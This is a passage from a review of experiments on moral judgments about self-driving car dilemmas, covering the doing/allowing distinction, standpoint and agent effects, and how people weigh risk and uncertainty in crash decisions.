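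Another, less respectable reason to prefer a default is to avoid punishment. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which people divided money and could take a selfish default option by doing nothing. They chose it more often when somebody could punish them. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits may have a similar motive for describing a decision as the car's default.

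### A ban, a weight or a tie-breaker

A programmer who wants to keep some version of the distinction can make it as strong or as weak as she likes. Let *n* be the number of people who die if the car follows its default, and *k* the number who die if it swerves. The rule is

swerve only if *w* × *k* < *n*,

where *w* is the weight on a death caused by swerving. If *w* is 1, the distinction is a *tie-breaker*, and the car stays in its lane only when swerving wouldn't reduce the number of deaths. As *w* grows without limit, the rule becomes a *ban* on swerving into anyone. Values in between make the distinction a *weight* that enough lives can overcome. With one person in the path of the swerve, the three versions return:

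| People in the car's lane | Tie-breaker (*w* = 1) | Weight (*w* = 3) | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | Swerve | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | Swerve | Swerve | Stay |

The experiments provide only rough evidence about *w*. Someone who would rather let Sam's train roll toward three men than switch it toward two has a *w* of at least 1.5, and few participants made that choice. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 48 people compared leaving an infection untreated, with a 20% chance of brain damage, to giving a treatment with a 15% chance. Only 13% of the comparisons favoured doing nothing, which requires a *w* of at least 1.33, although here the same patient bears both risks. Someone who won't push one man off the footbridge to save five has a *w* of at least 5. No single number fits all of these cases, but for a swerving car, which doesn't use its victim as a means,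 the evidence suggests treating the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a tie-breaker or giving it a small weight. A ban would come close to the conservative reading of German criminal law.

The formula fails in the case of the mother and child, where staying on course kills both and swerving kills one. With *w* = 3, the car compares 3 with 2 and stays on course, so both die. The weight was meant to protect people who would survive if the car followed its default, but here nobody would. The programmer can correct this by applying *w* only to such people and counting everyone else once. The car then compares 1 with 2 and swerves. A ban needs the same exception, since without it the car would kill a second person to protect someone who will die anyway.

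## How answers change with the question, the standpoint and the agent

The evidence that people put little weight on swerving comes from answers to several different questions. Visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on the crash they preferred, while participants who read about Sam and the runaway train ranked his behaviour from better to worse. Most of the experiments on doing and allowing harm also concerned a human being, not a machine. Under the first premise of the derivation, all these answers count as evidence of what people think a machine may do. A programmer can rely on that premise only if the answers stay much the same when the question changes, when participants imagine themselves in a different position, and when a machine makes the choice instead of a person.

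### Approving, buying and acting

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of cars that minimize deaths but are less keen to buy one. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) cites the final 2016 version of Bonnefon and colleagues' paper for the finding that people would rather buy a car that protects its occupants.

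A person can want everyone else's car to sacrifice its passenger and still buy one that won't, without contradicting herself. Suppose that every accident in a town involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and that all the residents drive and walk about equally often. If every car sacrifices its passenger, each accident kills one resident instead of ten, so everyone is safer. But each buyer is a little safer still in a car that protects her, whatever her neighbours drive.

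Manufacturers need to know what people will buy, but people's answers to that question don't show what they consider permissible. Asking about buying also changes the standpoint from which people answer. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people want to minimize deaths when they think about society as a whole, but reject sacrificing the passengers when they think about themselves and their families. Kallioinen and colleagues mention a proposal by Martin and colleagues that this gap may close if people explicitly consider the accident both as a passenger and as a pedestrian.

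What people do in a simulation can differ even more from what they approve of. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 26 experiments, several of which compare participants' actions in the footbridge case with their answers to a survey. The table gives the share who chose to sacrifice the man on the bridge:

| Participants | In virtual reality | In a survey |
|---|---|---|
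| 40 | 70% | 20% |
| 62 | 63.3% | 10% |
| 48 (figures for those who drank a placebo instead of alcohol) | 75% | 25% |
| 82 (figures for those who had to push) | 52.6% | 18.2% |
| 40 | 54% | 41% |

In every row, most people sacrificed the man in virtual reality, but most survey respondents rejected the sacrifice. A decision rule would therefore allow the push if it copied the behaviour and forbid it if it copied the judgments.

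These experiments changed the medium along with the question, so the headset may explain part of the gap, though the evidence is mixed. In a version of the trolley problem, 89% of participants sacrificed one person to save several in an immersive simulation, compared with 67% on a desktop computer. But in two driving experiments, with 85 and 93 participants, answers differed little between a headset and a flat screen, or between a realistic scene and text. Among 107 people given the footbridge case, 43% chose the sacrifice in virtual reality and 30.8% in text, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

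A participant may also push the man in haste and think a moment later that it was wrong, or push him because he isn't real.

Faulhaber and colleagues offered the results of a driving experiment with 189 participants as guidelines for driverless cars, and Bergmann and colleagues analysed the experiment further. Drivers mostly steered so as to hit fewer people. When five to seven pedestrians were in danger, 70% of drivers were willing to sacrifice themselves. They spared children rather than adults about 90% of the time, and whether people stood on the street or the pavement made little difference. Yet in another study, in which 15 people took turns as the driver and as the passenger of a self-driving car, nobody sacrificed themselves. That sample is tiny, but the contrast suggests that the willingness to die for others in a simulator depends a good deal on the set-up.

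Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues that is more directly relevant to programmers. Some participants drove in a simulator, while others decided how to program a self-driving car. Those programming the car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than the drivers were. So even if drivers behaved consistently, their behaviour might not match how they would want an engineer to program the car.

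Simulated driving also tests perception and reflexes. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. By their figures, only 43% made the choice that spared more lives when there was one pedestrian on one side and five on the other, and only 62.5% did so when one side was empty and there were five people on the other. Presumably none of these drivers thought it permissible to hit five people to avoid an empty stretch of road. Eye-tracking showed that they seldom glanced left or right at the critical moment, so many probably never saw that they had a choice.

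### "Permissible" and "should"

People's answers also depend on which moral word the question contains. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put two questions to 1,002 American adults about a dilemma from a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Someone at a switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Participants said whether it was morally permissible to divert the train, and whether the agent should divert it:

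| | Should divert | Should not divert |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 626 | 43 |
| Impermissible | 89 | 244 |

The 43 people who called the diversion permissible but advised against it gave consistent answers. The 89 who called it impermissible but said the agent should do it are harder to understand. They make up 27% of everyone who called it impermissible.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it, so that the agent does what she should and still does wrong. Or two mental processes may run in parallel, a fast one that forbids deliberate harm to an uninvolved person and a slower one that weighs the outcomes. If the duty only overrides the prohibition, these 89 people may think that both courses are wrong. In the notation of the opening section, *P(A)* is then empty, although they have a definite view about what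 the agent should do. To capture their full view, a programmer would have to ask both which courses are permissible and what the agent should do.

Chen and Xie asked whether it was permissible to divert the train, but not whether it was permissible to leave it alone. The 626 people in the first cell may therefore include some who think the agent must divert the train and others who think either course is allowed. Finding out what belongs in *P(A)* requires a separate question about each option, which the Moral Machine doesn't include either.

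### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Most vignettes describe an accident from the outside. Frank and colleagues instead had some participants imagine that they were in it. A self-driving car is heading for one pedestrian and can avoid him only by swerving, which would kill its one passenger. Participants chose the outcome they believed the car should be programmed to produce. They imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five seconds or thirty seconds to answer. The first study recruited 807 Americans, of whom 609 remained in the analysis:

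| Condition | Share who sacrificed the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| As the pedestrian | 22.8% |
| As an observer | 30.7% |
| As the passenger | 32.4% |
| With five seconds to answer | 21.5% |
| With thirty seconds to answer | 36.5% |

People somewhat favoured the position they imagined themselves in. About two thirds of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger, whereas pure self-interest would have led nearly all of them to choose the opposite. The observers' answers were close to the passengers', so an outside observer's answer isn't necessarily a compromise between the two parties. With these numbers, though, the observers' answers don't differ reliably from the pedestrians' either.

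Frank and colleagues measured the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 0.48 for the passengers (32.4% to 67.6%) and 0.30 for the pedestrians (22.8% to 77.2%). After adjusting for factors such as age and sex, they estimated the ratio of the two odds at 1.64. Across their six online studies, the ratio ranged from 1.55 to 1.86, but it was not statistically significant in the last two.

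In the third study, putting a second passenger in the car multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 1.93, and imagining oneself as the passenger instead of the pedestrian multiplied them by 1.86. The participant's position therefore affected the answer about as much as an additional life did. A programmer who wanted to know how many passengers outweigh a pedestrian would get different numbers depending on whether participants imagined themselves as the passenger or the pedestrian.

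The time limit made a larger difference than the position, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. A software fault let participants exceed the limit, so Frank and colleagues excluded people who took too long in the five-second condition and people who answered in under seven seconds in the thirty-second condition. The remaining fast and slow responders may have differed in other ways. If the difference is real, the slower answers are probably more relevant to an engineer, who has months to write a program.

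Participants might have spared the pedestrian only because they wanted the car to do something, or because they saw the passenger's death as the normal outcome. Frank and colleagues tested these explanations in their second study by reversing the default path. The car was now heading for a barrier, which would kill the passenger, and could save him only by swerving into the pedestrian. If participants wanted the car to act, they would now sacrifice the pedestrian more often. If they favored the passenger's death because it seemed the normal outcome, they would sacrifice the pedestrian even less often than before. If they simply thought that the pedestrian should live, the reversal would make no difference.

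The reversal had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.16). If 30% of people would sacrifice the pedestrian when the car is heading toward him, this odds ratio implies that about 27% would do so when it is heading toward the barrier, with a plausible range of 22% to 33%. A large omission bias in this dilemma is therefore unlikely, which is consistent with the weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine.

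Kallioinen and colleagues also varied the participants' standpoint, along with whether the car drove itself or had a human driver. In their first study, 184 German speakers watched accidents through a headset as a passenger, an observer or a pedestrian in the smaller or larger of two groups. They couldn't steer, but saw the car veer each way, with the animation stopping just before impact, and then chose the more acceptable outcome. One scenario set children against twice as many adults, another people on the pavement against twice as many on the road, and a third two car occupants against two pedestrians. A second study used simpler animations and varied the situations more finely.

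People who imagined themselves as pedestrians preferred to endanger the car's occupants rather than themselves, but they showed no such tendency when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. Self-preservation would predict the same preference in both cases, because the participant's life is equally at stake. Imagining oneself as a pedestrian may make one moral argument more vivid, that the people in the car created the danger and should bear it. Rule 9 of the German ethics commission similarly forbids those who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't. The same argument would also help explain why so many of Frank and colleagues' participants spared the pedestrian when they imagined themselves as passengers.

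If that is right, a change of standpoint may draw attention to a reason that an observer overlooks, as well as introducing a selfish bias that researchers should remove. The experiments can't distinguish these two effects, because a pedestrian moved by the argument and one who just wants to live would both endanger the people in the car.

### Human or machine

A *value fork* is a case in which people think a machine and a human should decide the same dilemma differently. If such forks are common, a programmer can't base a self-driving car's rules on people's answers about trolley drivers and doctors.

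In one of the first tests, Malle and colleagues gave participants the mine train dilemma with either a repairman or a repair robot at the switch. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants thought it more permissible for the robot than for the human to sacrifice one miner for four. Far fewer called the sacrifice morally wrong when the robot made it. Participants blamed the human considerably more for acting than for refraining, but they blamed the robot almost as much for refraining as for acting. These results suggest that people expect a machine to maximize the number of survivors but that they give a human more freedom not to.

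Later results don't point in one direction. The table collects those that compare a machine with a human:

| Experiments | Dilemma | How judgments of the machine differed |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues (2015) | Mine train | Sacrificing one for four was more permissible |
| Malle and colleagues (2025), thirteen studies | Variants of the trolley problem | Similar norms, but more blame for inaction |
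| Chu and Liu (2023) | Cases that use the victim as a means | More people said that it should make the sacrifice |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, third experiment | Trolley problem | Acting was less permissible and more blameworthy |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, third experiment | Footbridge | No difference |
| Kallioinen and colleagues | Car accidents | Somewhat stronger preference for minimizing harm |
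| Kneer and Viehoff (2025) | Scarce resources | More people said that it should put fairness before total benefit |
| Chen and Xie | Mine train | No clear difference |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues mention another experiment, by Komatsu and colleagues, in which people's judgments of wrongness were the same whether the agent was a human or a robot. Chen and Xie report that Malle and colleagues, in later work covering thirteen studies, found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms but blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing. People can assign blame differently while agreeing about what is permissible, because blame also depends on what the agent could be expected to manage under pressure, and they may sympathize with a repairman who freezes.

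The two sets of results on sacrificing someone as a means are hard to reconcile. In Chu and Liu's study, people judged machines and humans differently in cases where the victim's body is needed to save the others. In the third experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, which PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* summarizes, people judged them differently in the trolley problem but not in the footbridge case. People in that experiment were stricter with the machine, the reverse of what Malle and colleagues had found in 2015.

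The wording of the questions may be part of the explanation. According to PsyPost, participants in that third experiment rated the human's and the machine's choices as equally moral and equally wrong. They judged the machine more harshly in the trolley problem only when they rated how permissible the action was and how much blame it deserved. So whether a study finds a value fork can depend on which question it asks, even with the same people and the same case.

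Another reason is that a standard trolley problem leaves little room for a difference. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff, in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), argue that a value fork is unlikely to appear where most participants already favour saving the larger number. In Chen and Xie's own experiment, for example, 73.1% said that the repairman should divert the train and 78.7% said that the robot should. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the robot's figure being anywhere from about two percentage points lower than the repairman's to about thirteen points higher. That range rules out a large fork in which fewer people want the robot to act, but leaves open a moderate one in which more do, as Malle and colleagues first reported.

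Kneer and Viehoff found that, when scarce resources are being allocated, more people said an AI system should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than said a human should. This is the most relevant result for the hospital's triage software, and it goes against the idea that people want machines to maximize benefits. If fairness means giving patients an equal chance, the public may accept a lottery more readily from software than from a doctor.

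People's answers may differ between the resource cases and the train cases because saving four miners instead of one only requires a machine to count them, while allocating a drug by total benefit requires it to rank patients by how much each would gain. People might trust a machine to count but dislike it comparing patients' lives, which a fair procedure would avoid. None of these experiments tested this explanation, and the settings differ in other ways too.

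Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) found this aversion in decisions about human life and death. The finding is compatible with Malle and colleagues' first result, because someone can think that a robot shouldn't control the switch, but that if it does, it should save the four. A survey that puts the robot at the switch and offers only "divert" and "don't divert" doesn't let respondents express the first opinion. Some of those who refuse to let the robot divert the train may therefore be objecting to its role rather than to the choice.

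### When the engineers come into view

A robot's decisions have human authors, but most vignettes don't mention them. Chen and Xie tested whether it matters if they do. They divided their participants among four versions of the mine train. In one, a repairman stood at the switch, and in another, an advanced robot. A third version described the same robot but added that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth also mentioned the engineers, and asked whether it was permissible for them to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should. The results were:

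| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot much like the repairman when the vignette didn't mention engineers, but were more reluctant to accept the sacrifice when it did. The largest difference was between the robot on its own and the engineers. The share who said that the agent should divert the train was 13.4 percentage points lower for the engineers (*p* = .001). Compared with the repairman, this share was 4.8 points lower for the programmed robot and 7.8 points lower for the engineers, and neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance. Permissibility judgments were significantly lower for the programmed robot than for either the repairman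 or the robot on its own, while the same comparisons for the engineers were at or just short of the threshold.

The safest conclusion is that mentioning the engineers makes people stricter than they are about a robot that seems to act independently. It is less certain that people are also stricter with engineers than with a human at the switch. Chen and Xie planned these comparisons in advance, but they tested only one scenario and all their participants were American.

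They consider two explanations. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a policy. A repairman decides about one train, whereas engineers write a rule for every such train in the future. Or people may object to delegating a life-or-death decision to a machine, and mentioning programming reminds them that somebody chose to do so.

A large language model sorted participants' explanations into themes, so Chen and Xie treat the results as exploratory. In every version, most people appealed to the number of lives. The objection that a robot shouldn't make such decisions appeared in 7.6% of explanations about the robot on its own, 12.4% of those about the programmed robot and 5.6% of those about the engineers. This objection to delegation could explain some of the extra strictness toward the programmed robot. It doesn't explain the strictness toward the engineers well, because people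 raised it less often about them than about the robot on its own but still judged them more strictly. The dislike of a standing rule seems to explain that result better.

Another theme was that diverting the train is active killing, whereas leaving it alone only allows deaths. This appeared in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman and 12.0% about the engineers, but only 7.2% for either robot. People seem to care more about the distinction between doing and allowing harm when they judge a human. A programmer who bases the penalty for swerving on judgments about robots might therefore set it lower than one who uses judgments about the engineers.

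The result may also explain why earlier experiments disagree. Some participants who read about a robot will think unprompted of the people behind it, and others will see an independent agent. The split may depend on small details, such as whether the robot is "advanced" or belongs to a company. If thinking of the designers makes people stricter, two studies could get opposite results because their descriptions of the machine suggest different things about who is responsible. Chen and Xie found no sign that the effect depends on how much people know about AI, so ignorance of how robots work is probably not the cause. But their vignette didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might well be more lenient when no engineer had directly chosen the response.

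### What a programmer should ask

Some of this variation does not matter for a rule that follows the majority. In the mine train case, most people favoured diverting the train whichever agent they judged, and whether they said what was permissible or what the agent should do. In Frank and colleagues' first study, most people spared the pedestrian from every standpoint. In the footbridge case, however, the majority changed sides between judging in the survey and acting in the simulation. A programmer who wants only the majority view should therefore worry most about whether people are judging, acting or buying.

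A rule that needs exact weights is more vulnerable to these changes in people's answers. Whether a second passenger should outweigh a pedestrian, or how much worse it is to kill by swerving, depends on the size of people's preferences as well as their direction, so a shift of ten or fifteen points can change what the car does.

The derivation needs judgments of permissibility, so a researcher should ask separately whether each available option is permissible. If people allow more than one, also asking what should happen can help to choose between them. Purchases and steering movements are poor evidence about *P(A)*, though they are useful for predicting how a product will sell or how a driver will react.

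The choice of standpoint is harder. A passenger agreed to ride in the car and may have paid for it, so a manufacturer could argue that the passenger's view should count for more. The pedestrian never agreed to anything and gains nothing from the journey, which is an argument for giving the pedestrian's view more weight. An observer has no stake but may overlook what matters to those who do. A reasonable compromise would be to have each participant consider the accident from every position before answering, as Martin and colleagues suggest. This at least prevents the answer from depending on which position the researcher mentioned.

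The engineers are the most suitable agent to ask about, because the programmer has to decide what she may write, and a question about a robot leaves that act out. Chen and Xie point out that people may accept a machine's behaviour and then find it inappropriate once they learn that somebody programmed it deliberately. They would very likely learn this after a fatal crash. But someone who prefers to judge the machine could reply that the victims are affected by what the car does, and that planning an act doesn't make it worse.

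These recommendations depend on reasons about consent, responsibility and fairness that the experiments' percentages don't provide. Frank and colleagues can measure how far a passenger's answer differs from a pedestrian's, but the difference doesn't show whose answer should count. A researcher could ask the public whose answer should count, but would again have to choose whether participants answer as passengers, pedestrians or observers, and whether the question is about a car or the people who program it.

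## What people judge permissible when outcomes are uncertain

Sam the mechanic and the repairman at the switch knew exactly who would die if they acted and who would die if they didn't, but a car has only estimates. Decision theorists call it *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and *uncertainty* when she doesn't. If people judge possible deaths by different standards from certain ones, a programmer can't apply their answers about trolleys to a car.

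### Whether cars face such dilemmas

Many engineers doubt that people's answers to trolley problems matter. In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall called for a move away from trolley problems and toward risk management, and Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, finds that most of the engineering literature rejects the trolley problem. Sensor readings contain noise, so a car never has the complete knowledge that a vignette gives its reader. Accidents in which every option kills someone must be very rare, and some engineers think work on them wastes resources. They aim to avoid collisions, and they call the car they are designing the "ego-vehicle" and other vehicles "obstacles".

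The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that a dilemma on the road can arise only if the accident is unavoidable and the car still has enough control to determine whom it hits, two conditions that seldom occur together.

Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, bases a similar objection on the physics of driving. Swerving is much riskier than braking in a straight line, partly because a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left for slowing it down. A car should therefore swerve only if it knows that hitting something beside its lane would be less harmful by enough to outweigh the added risk. Davnall argues that much of the information it would need is unavailable, because sensors are limited and sharing data between cars raises privacy problems, so it is extremely unlikely that anyone could reasonably require a car to swerve.

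Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan replied in 2019 that ordinary driving distributes risk among road users, and that the dilemma reappears in the accident statistics. When a car passes between a cyclist and a truck, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. Suppose that, over a billion such manoeuvres, driving slightly closer to the cyclist causes ten more cyclist deaths and prevents the deaths of twenty motorists in collisions with trucks. Whoever sets the distance then chooses between these outcomes for the whole fleet, even though no single car has to choose between victims.

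This reply answers the objection that such dilemmas are rare. It also avoids Davnall's argument, because a car has to choose a position in its lane whether or not it brakes. But it doesn't show that people's judgments about deaths that are certain also apply to tiny risks. A cyclist accepts some danger in order to get to work, whereas the man on the side track gains nothing from the trolley. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids suspected that judgments about risks differ in kind from judgments about certain outcomes, and experiments can test this.

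### Trading probability against severity

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) ran three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. In the first two studies, a trolley was heading for five people who had some chance of getting out of its way. Diverting it would certainly kill one other person.

A rule that minimizes collisions would let the trolley run on as soon as the five have any chance of escape, because hitting them is then less likely than hitting the one. Someone who multiplies the probability of a crash by the number of people it would kill gets the *expected* number of deaths. On that basis the trolley should go toward the one person until the chance of hitting the five falls to one in five:

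| Chance that the trolley hits the five | Expected deaths if it runs on | Expected deaths if diverted | Share who would divert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 92% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 91% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 49% |

Hardly anyone changed sides when the five gained a 1% chance of escape, so most participants were not trying to minimize collisions. The mere presence of risk also did not cause the abrupt change that some critics of the trolley problem had predicted. When the expected deaths were equal, opinion was evenly split, as it would be if everyone multiplied the number of people at risk by their chance of dying and then had no reason to prefer either side. However, with roughly a hundred people per scenario, the true share favoring one side could be anywhere from about 39% to 59%.

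The scenarios in between suggest that people do not strictly multiply deaths by their probability. When the trolley had a 50% chance of hitting the five, letting it run on would cause 2.5 expected deaths, still more than one, so people who multiply should have been as willing to divert it as before. Instead, the share willing to divert it fell gradually as the five's chance of escape rose from 20% to 50% to 80%. Some participants may have wanted to keep the chance that nobody would die, which diverting the trolley eliminates.

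The third study makes that explanation less likely. An empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of an accident with the single worker was always 1%, while for the five it was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%, so everyone would very probably survive whichever side the car favoured. These probabilities were a hundredth of those in the trolley study, yet the answers were almost the same. When the probabilities were equal, 90% put the single worker at risk, and the share fell steadily as the risk to the five fell. This similarity supports Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. Part of the reason for it may be that people compare the numbers on the page, and 0.2 against 1 looks much like 20 against 100.

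Experiments without any risk suggest another possible explanation for the gradual decline. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann kept an action's harmful side effect constant and varied the good it did. People's judgments of how justified the action was depended on the ratio of people helped to people harmed, and on the kind of change the action caused. If people judge expected deaths in the same way, their support for diverting the trolley should weaken as the ratio falls from five to one toward one to one. Dividing both probabilities by a hundred leaves this ratio unchanged, although the difference in expected deaths shrinks from 4 to 0.04. Engelmann and Waldmann later developed a computational model of judgments about actions with several outcomes in *How to weigh lives* (2022).

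A program that always picks the option with fewer expected deaths would make the same choice whether the alternative had 1.1 times or five times as many. Its choice would often match the majority's, but when the expected deaths were nearly equal, it would go against the judgment of almost half the public.

People also care about features that change neither the probability of a crash nor its severity. Krügel describes an experiment he ran with Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, in which 1,138 Americans judged a dilemma under risk. In some versions, one of the car's two manoeuvres included stopping after a collision, calling the police and recording the accident. Although the victims would die regardless, this conduct substantially affected which manoeuvre people chose and how moral they thought it was. What a car does after a collision is a practical issue, since in October 2023 a Cruise self-driving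 taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her several metres.

### Choosing a position in the lane

Krügel and Uhl's next experiment was closer to ordinary driving. In Krügel's description, participants positioned a self-driving car between two other road users, moving it left or right in 99 small steps. The closer the car was to one of them, the more likely it was to hit that one. A collision was very unlikely, but would kill everyone involved. The 1,807 participants were a representative sample of Germany, and each saw one of 29 traffic situations.

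The total chance of a collision was lowest exactly in the middle. Leaving the middle can still reduce the expected number of deaths, as these invented figures show for an empty self-driving car with five people in the car on its left and one in the car on its right:

| Per million journeys | Collisions on the left | Collisions on the right | All collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
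| Further to the right | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Participants put the car almost exactly in the middle when each neighbouring car had one occupant. When the numbers differed, they moved it toward the car with fewer people, and the greater the imbalance, the further they moved it. They thus accepted more collisions to make the worst ones less likely. The experiment doesn't show whether they weighted each life equally, because they saw the probabilities as red bars of different lengths rather than as numbers they could multiply.

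Some participants imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves, so that every step away from the middle increased their own risk, but they positioned the car much as the others did. They seem to have understood the task, since 92% of the 108 people from the same sample who took part in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, by contrast, found a gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. However, accepting an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying is much easier than accepting certain death, especially in an on-screen experiment.

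The results also appear to hold outside Germany. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority departed from the rule of minimizing accidents and weighed probability against severity. The gap between what people want for others and what they want for themselves disappeared in all eight countries. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify.

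Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree on the ethics of risk more easily than on the ethics of crashing. Their comparison with the Moral Machine somewhat favors this conclusion, because the clusters of countries there differed most over features such as age, status and sex, which a task about the number of people in each car leaves out. Countries might well disagree again if a slider placed a child on one side and an old man on the other.

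### When the driver has more to lose

People were less selfless when the risk to themselves was large. In experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed a car in which they were the driver. In the scenario, five pedestrians step into the car's path in a tunnel, and the car can either hit them or swerve into the wall. Participants saw figures for the chance of serious injury, including death.

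In the first experiment, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk of injury, which ranged from 10% to 90%. At every level, hitting the pedestrians would injure five times as many people on average as hitting the wall. Someone minimizing expected injuries would therefore always choose the wall, and would have more reason to do so at higher risks, because that choice would prevent more injuries on average. But the 94 participants became less willing to choose the wall as the shared risk rose.

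This looks inconsistent with Krügel and Uhl's third study, where changing the scale of the risks had little effect. The most likely explanation is that the driver's risk was the participant's own. A driver who protects strangers sacrifices little at a risk of 10% and much more at 90%, while someone comparing two groups of road workers sacrifices nothing at either level. This explanation also fits the German experiment, in which imagined passengers faced only tiny risks.

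In the second experiment, with 276 participants, the risks to the driver and the pedestrians varied independently. People chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was lower or the pedestrians' was higher, and the two risks interacted. Participants tended to choose the wall when the driver's risk was low, and chose it less often as that risk rose to medium or high.

The third experiment asked for an exact switching point. For each of five levels of driver risk, 111 people could tell the car always to hit the wall, always to hit the pedestrians, or to hit the wall only if the pedestrians' risk exceeded a level of their choice. Someone who counts all six people equally should switch when

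5 × (risk to the pedestrians) > (risk to the driver),

so a driver's risk of 50% would call for the wall as soon as the pedestrians' risk passed 10%. Someone who looked only at probabilities and ignored the numbers would wait until it passed 50%. The average switching point rose roughly in a straight line with the driver's risk, but by less than one percentage point for each point of driver risk, and de Melo and colleagues report that it was always below the driver's risk. The five pedestrians together therefore counted for more than the driver, but not necessarily for five times as much.

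Putting this average straight into a program would be a mistake. De Melo and colleagues counted "always the wall" as a switching point of 0 and "always the pedestrians" as 100. If 40 people in a hundred always chose the wall, 20 always chose the pedestrians, and 40 switched at 25%, the average would be 30%. None of them gave that answer, and the average would not show that 60 of them rejected any trade between the two risks.

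In the last experiment, 200 participants read what people had supposedly done in earlier studies. The driver's risk was always 90%. One group read that 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall when the pedestrians' risk was also 90%, and the other group read that 35% had. The first group chose the wall more often across the scenarios. This is a problem for a programmer looking for a stable pattern, because publishing the results of one survey could change the answers to the next. Still, de Melo and colleagues did not find the general shift toward self-protection that would be expected if players were purely selfish. Many drivers chose the wall even when they believed that most others did not.

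### When a probability is missing

These participants all knew or could see how likely each collision was. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, also studied cases in which the car can't estimate these probabilities. Their first experiment had 872 participants, according to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a Society for Risk Analysis press release. In the scenario, a pedestrian suddenly appears in the car's lane. The car can stay in its lane and brake, perhaps hitting the pedestrian, or swerve and brake, perhaps hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% for some participants and unknown for others, who read that the car's systems couldn't estimate it.

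When participants knew both probabilities, their answers varied considerably with the risk to the pedestrian. Nobody wanted the car to swerve when staying carried a 20% risk to the pedestrian and swerving carried a 50% risk to the bystander. When both risks were 50%, people still considered staying more acceptable. When the bystander's risk was unknown, the pedestrian's risk had less influence on the answers, and about 70% of participants wanted the car to stay. Someone who assumed the unknown risk was 50% would have answered exactly as in the version with known risks, so many participants evidently did not make that assumption.

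Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimize the expected loss. This default follows the ordinary rules of driving, makes the car easier to control and requires no information about the alternatives. Their participants came close to Davnall's recommendation. But the stated probabilities should already include the risk of losing control, so a participant who treats that risk as a further reason to stay in the lane is either counting it twice or doesn't believe the figures.

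Leaving out one probability clearly made people less responsive to the one they were given, but the evidence doesn't establish that they fell back on the default. The figure for staying was 70% when a risk was unknown, lower than the general figure of more than 85% in the press release, which doesn't tie that figure to particular probabilities. The unknown risk also always came from swerving, so someone with no attachment to the default might stay simply to avoid an unknown danger. A version with an unknown risk to the pedestrian and a 50% risk to the bystander would separate this motive from a preference for the default.

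Other experiments give little support to a general preference for the default. In each of these cases, the two options are equally harmful in expectation:

| Experiment | If the vehicle stays on course | If it changes course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meder and colleagues | 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian in the lane | 50% chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement | People rated staying as more acceptable |
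| Krügel and Uhl | 20% chance of killing five | One certain death | 51% stayed on course |
| Frank and colleagues, first study | A pedestrian dies | The passenger dies | About a quarter stayed on course |
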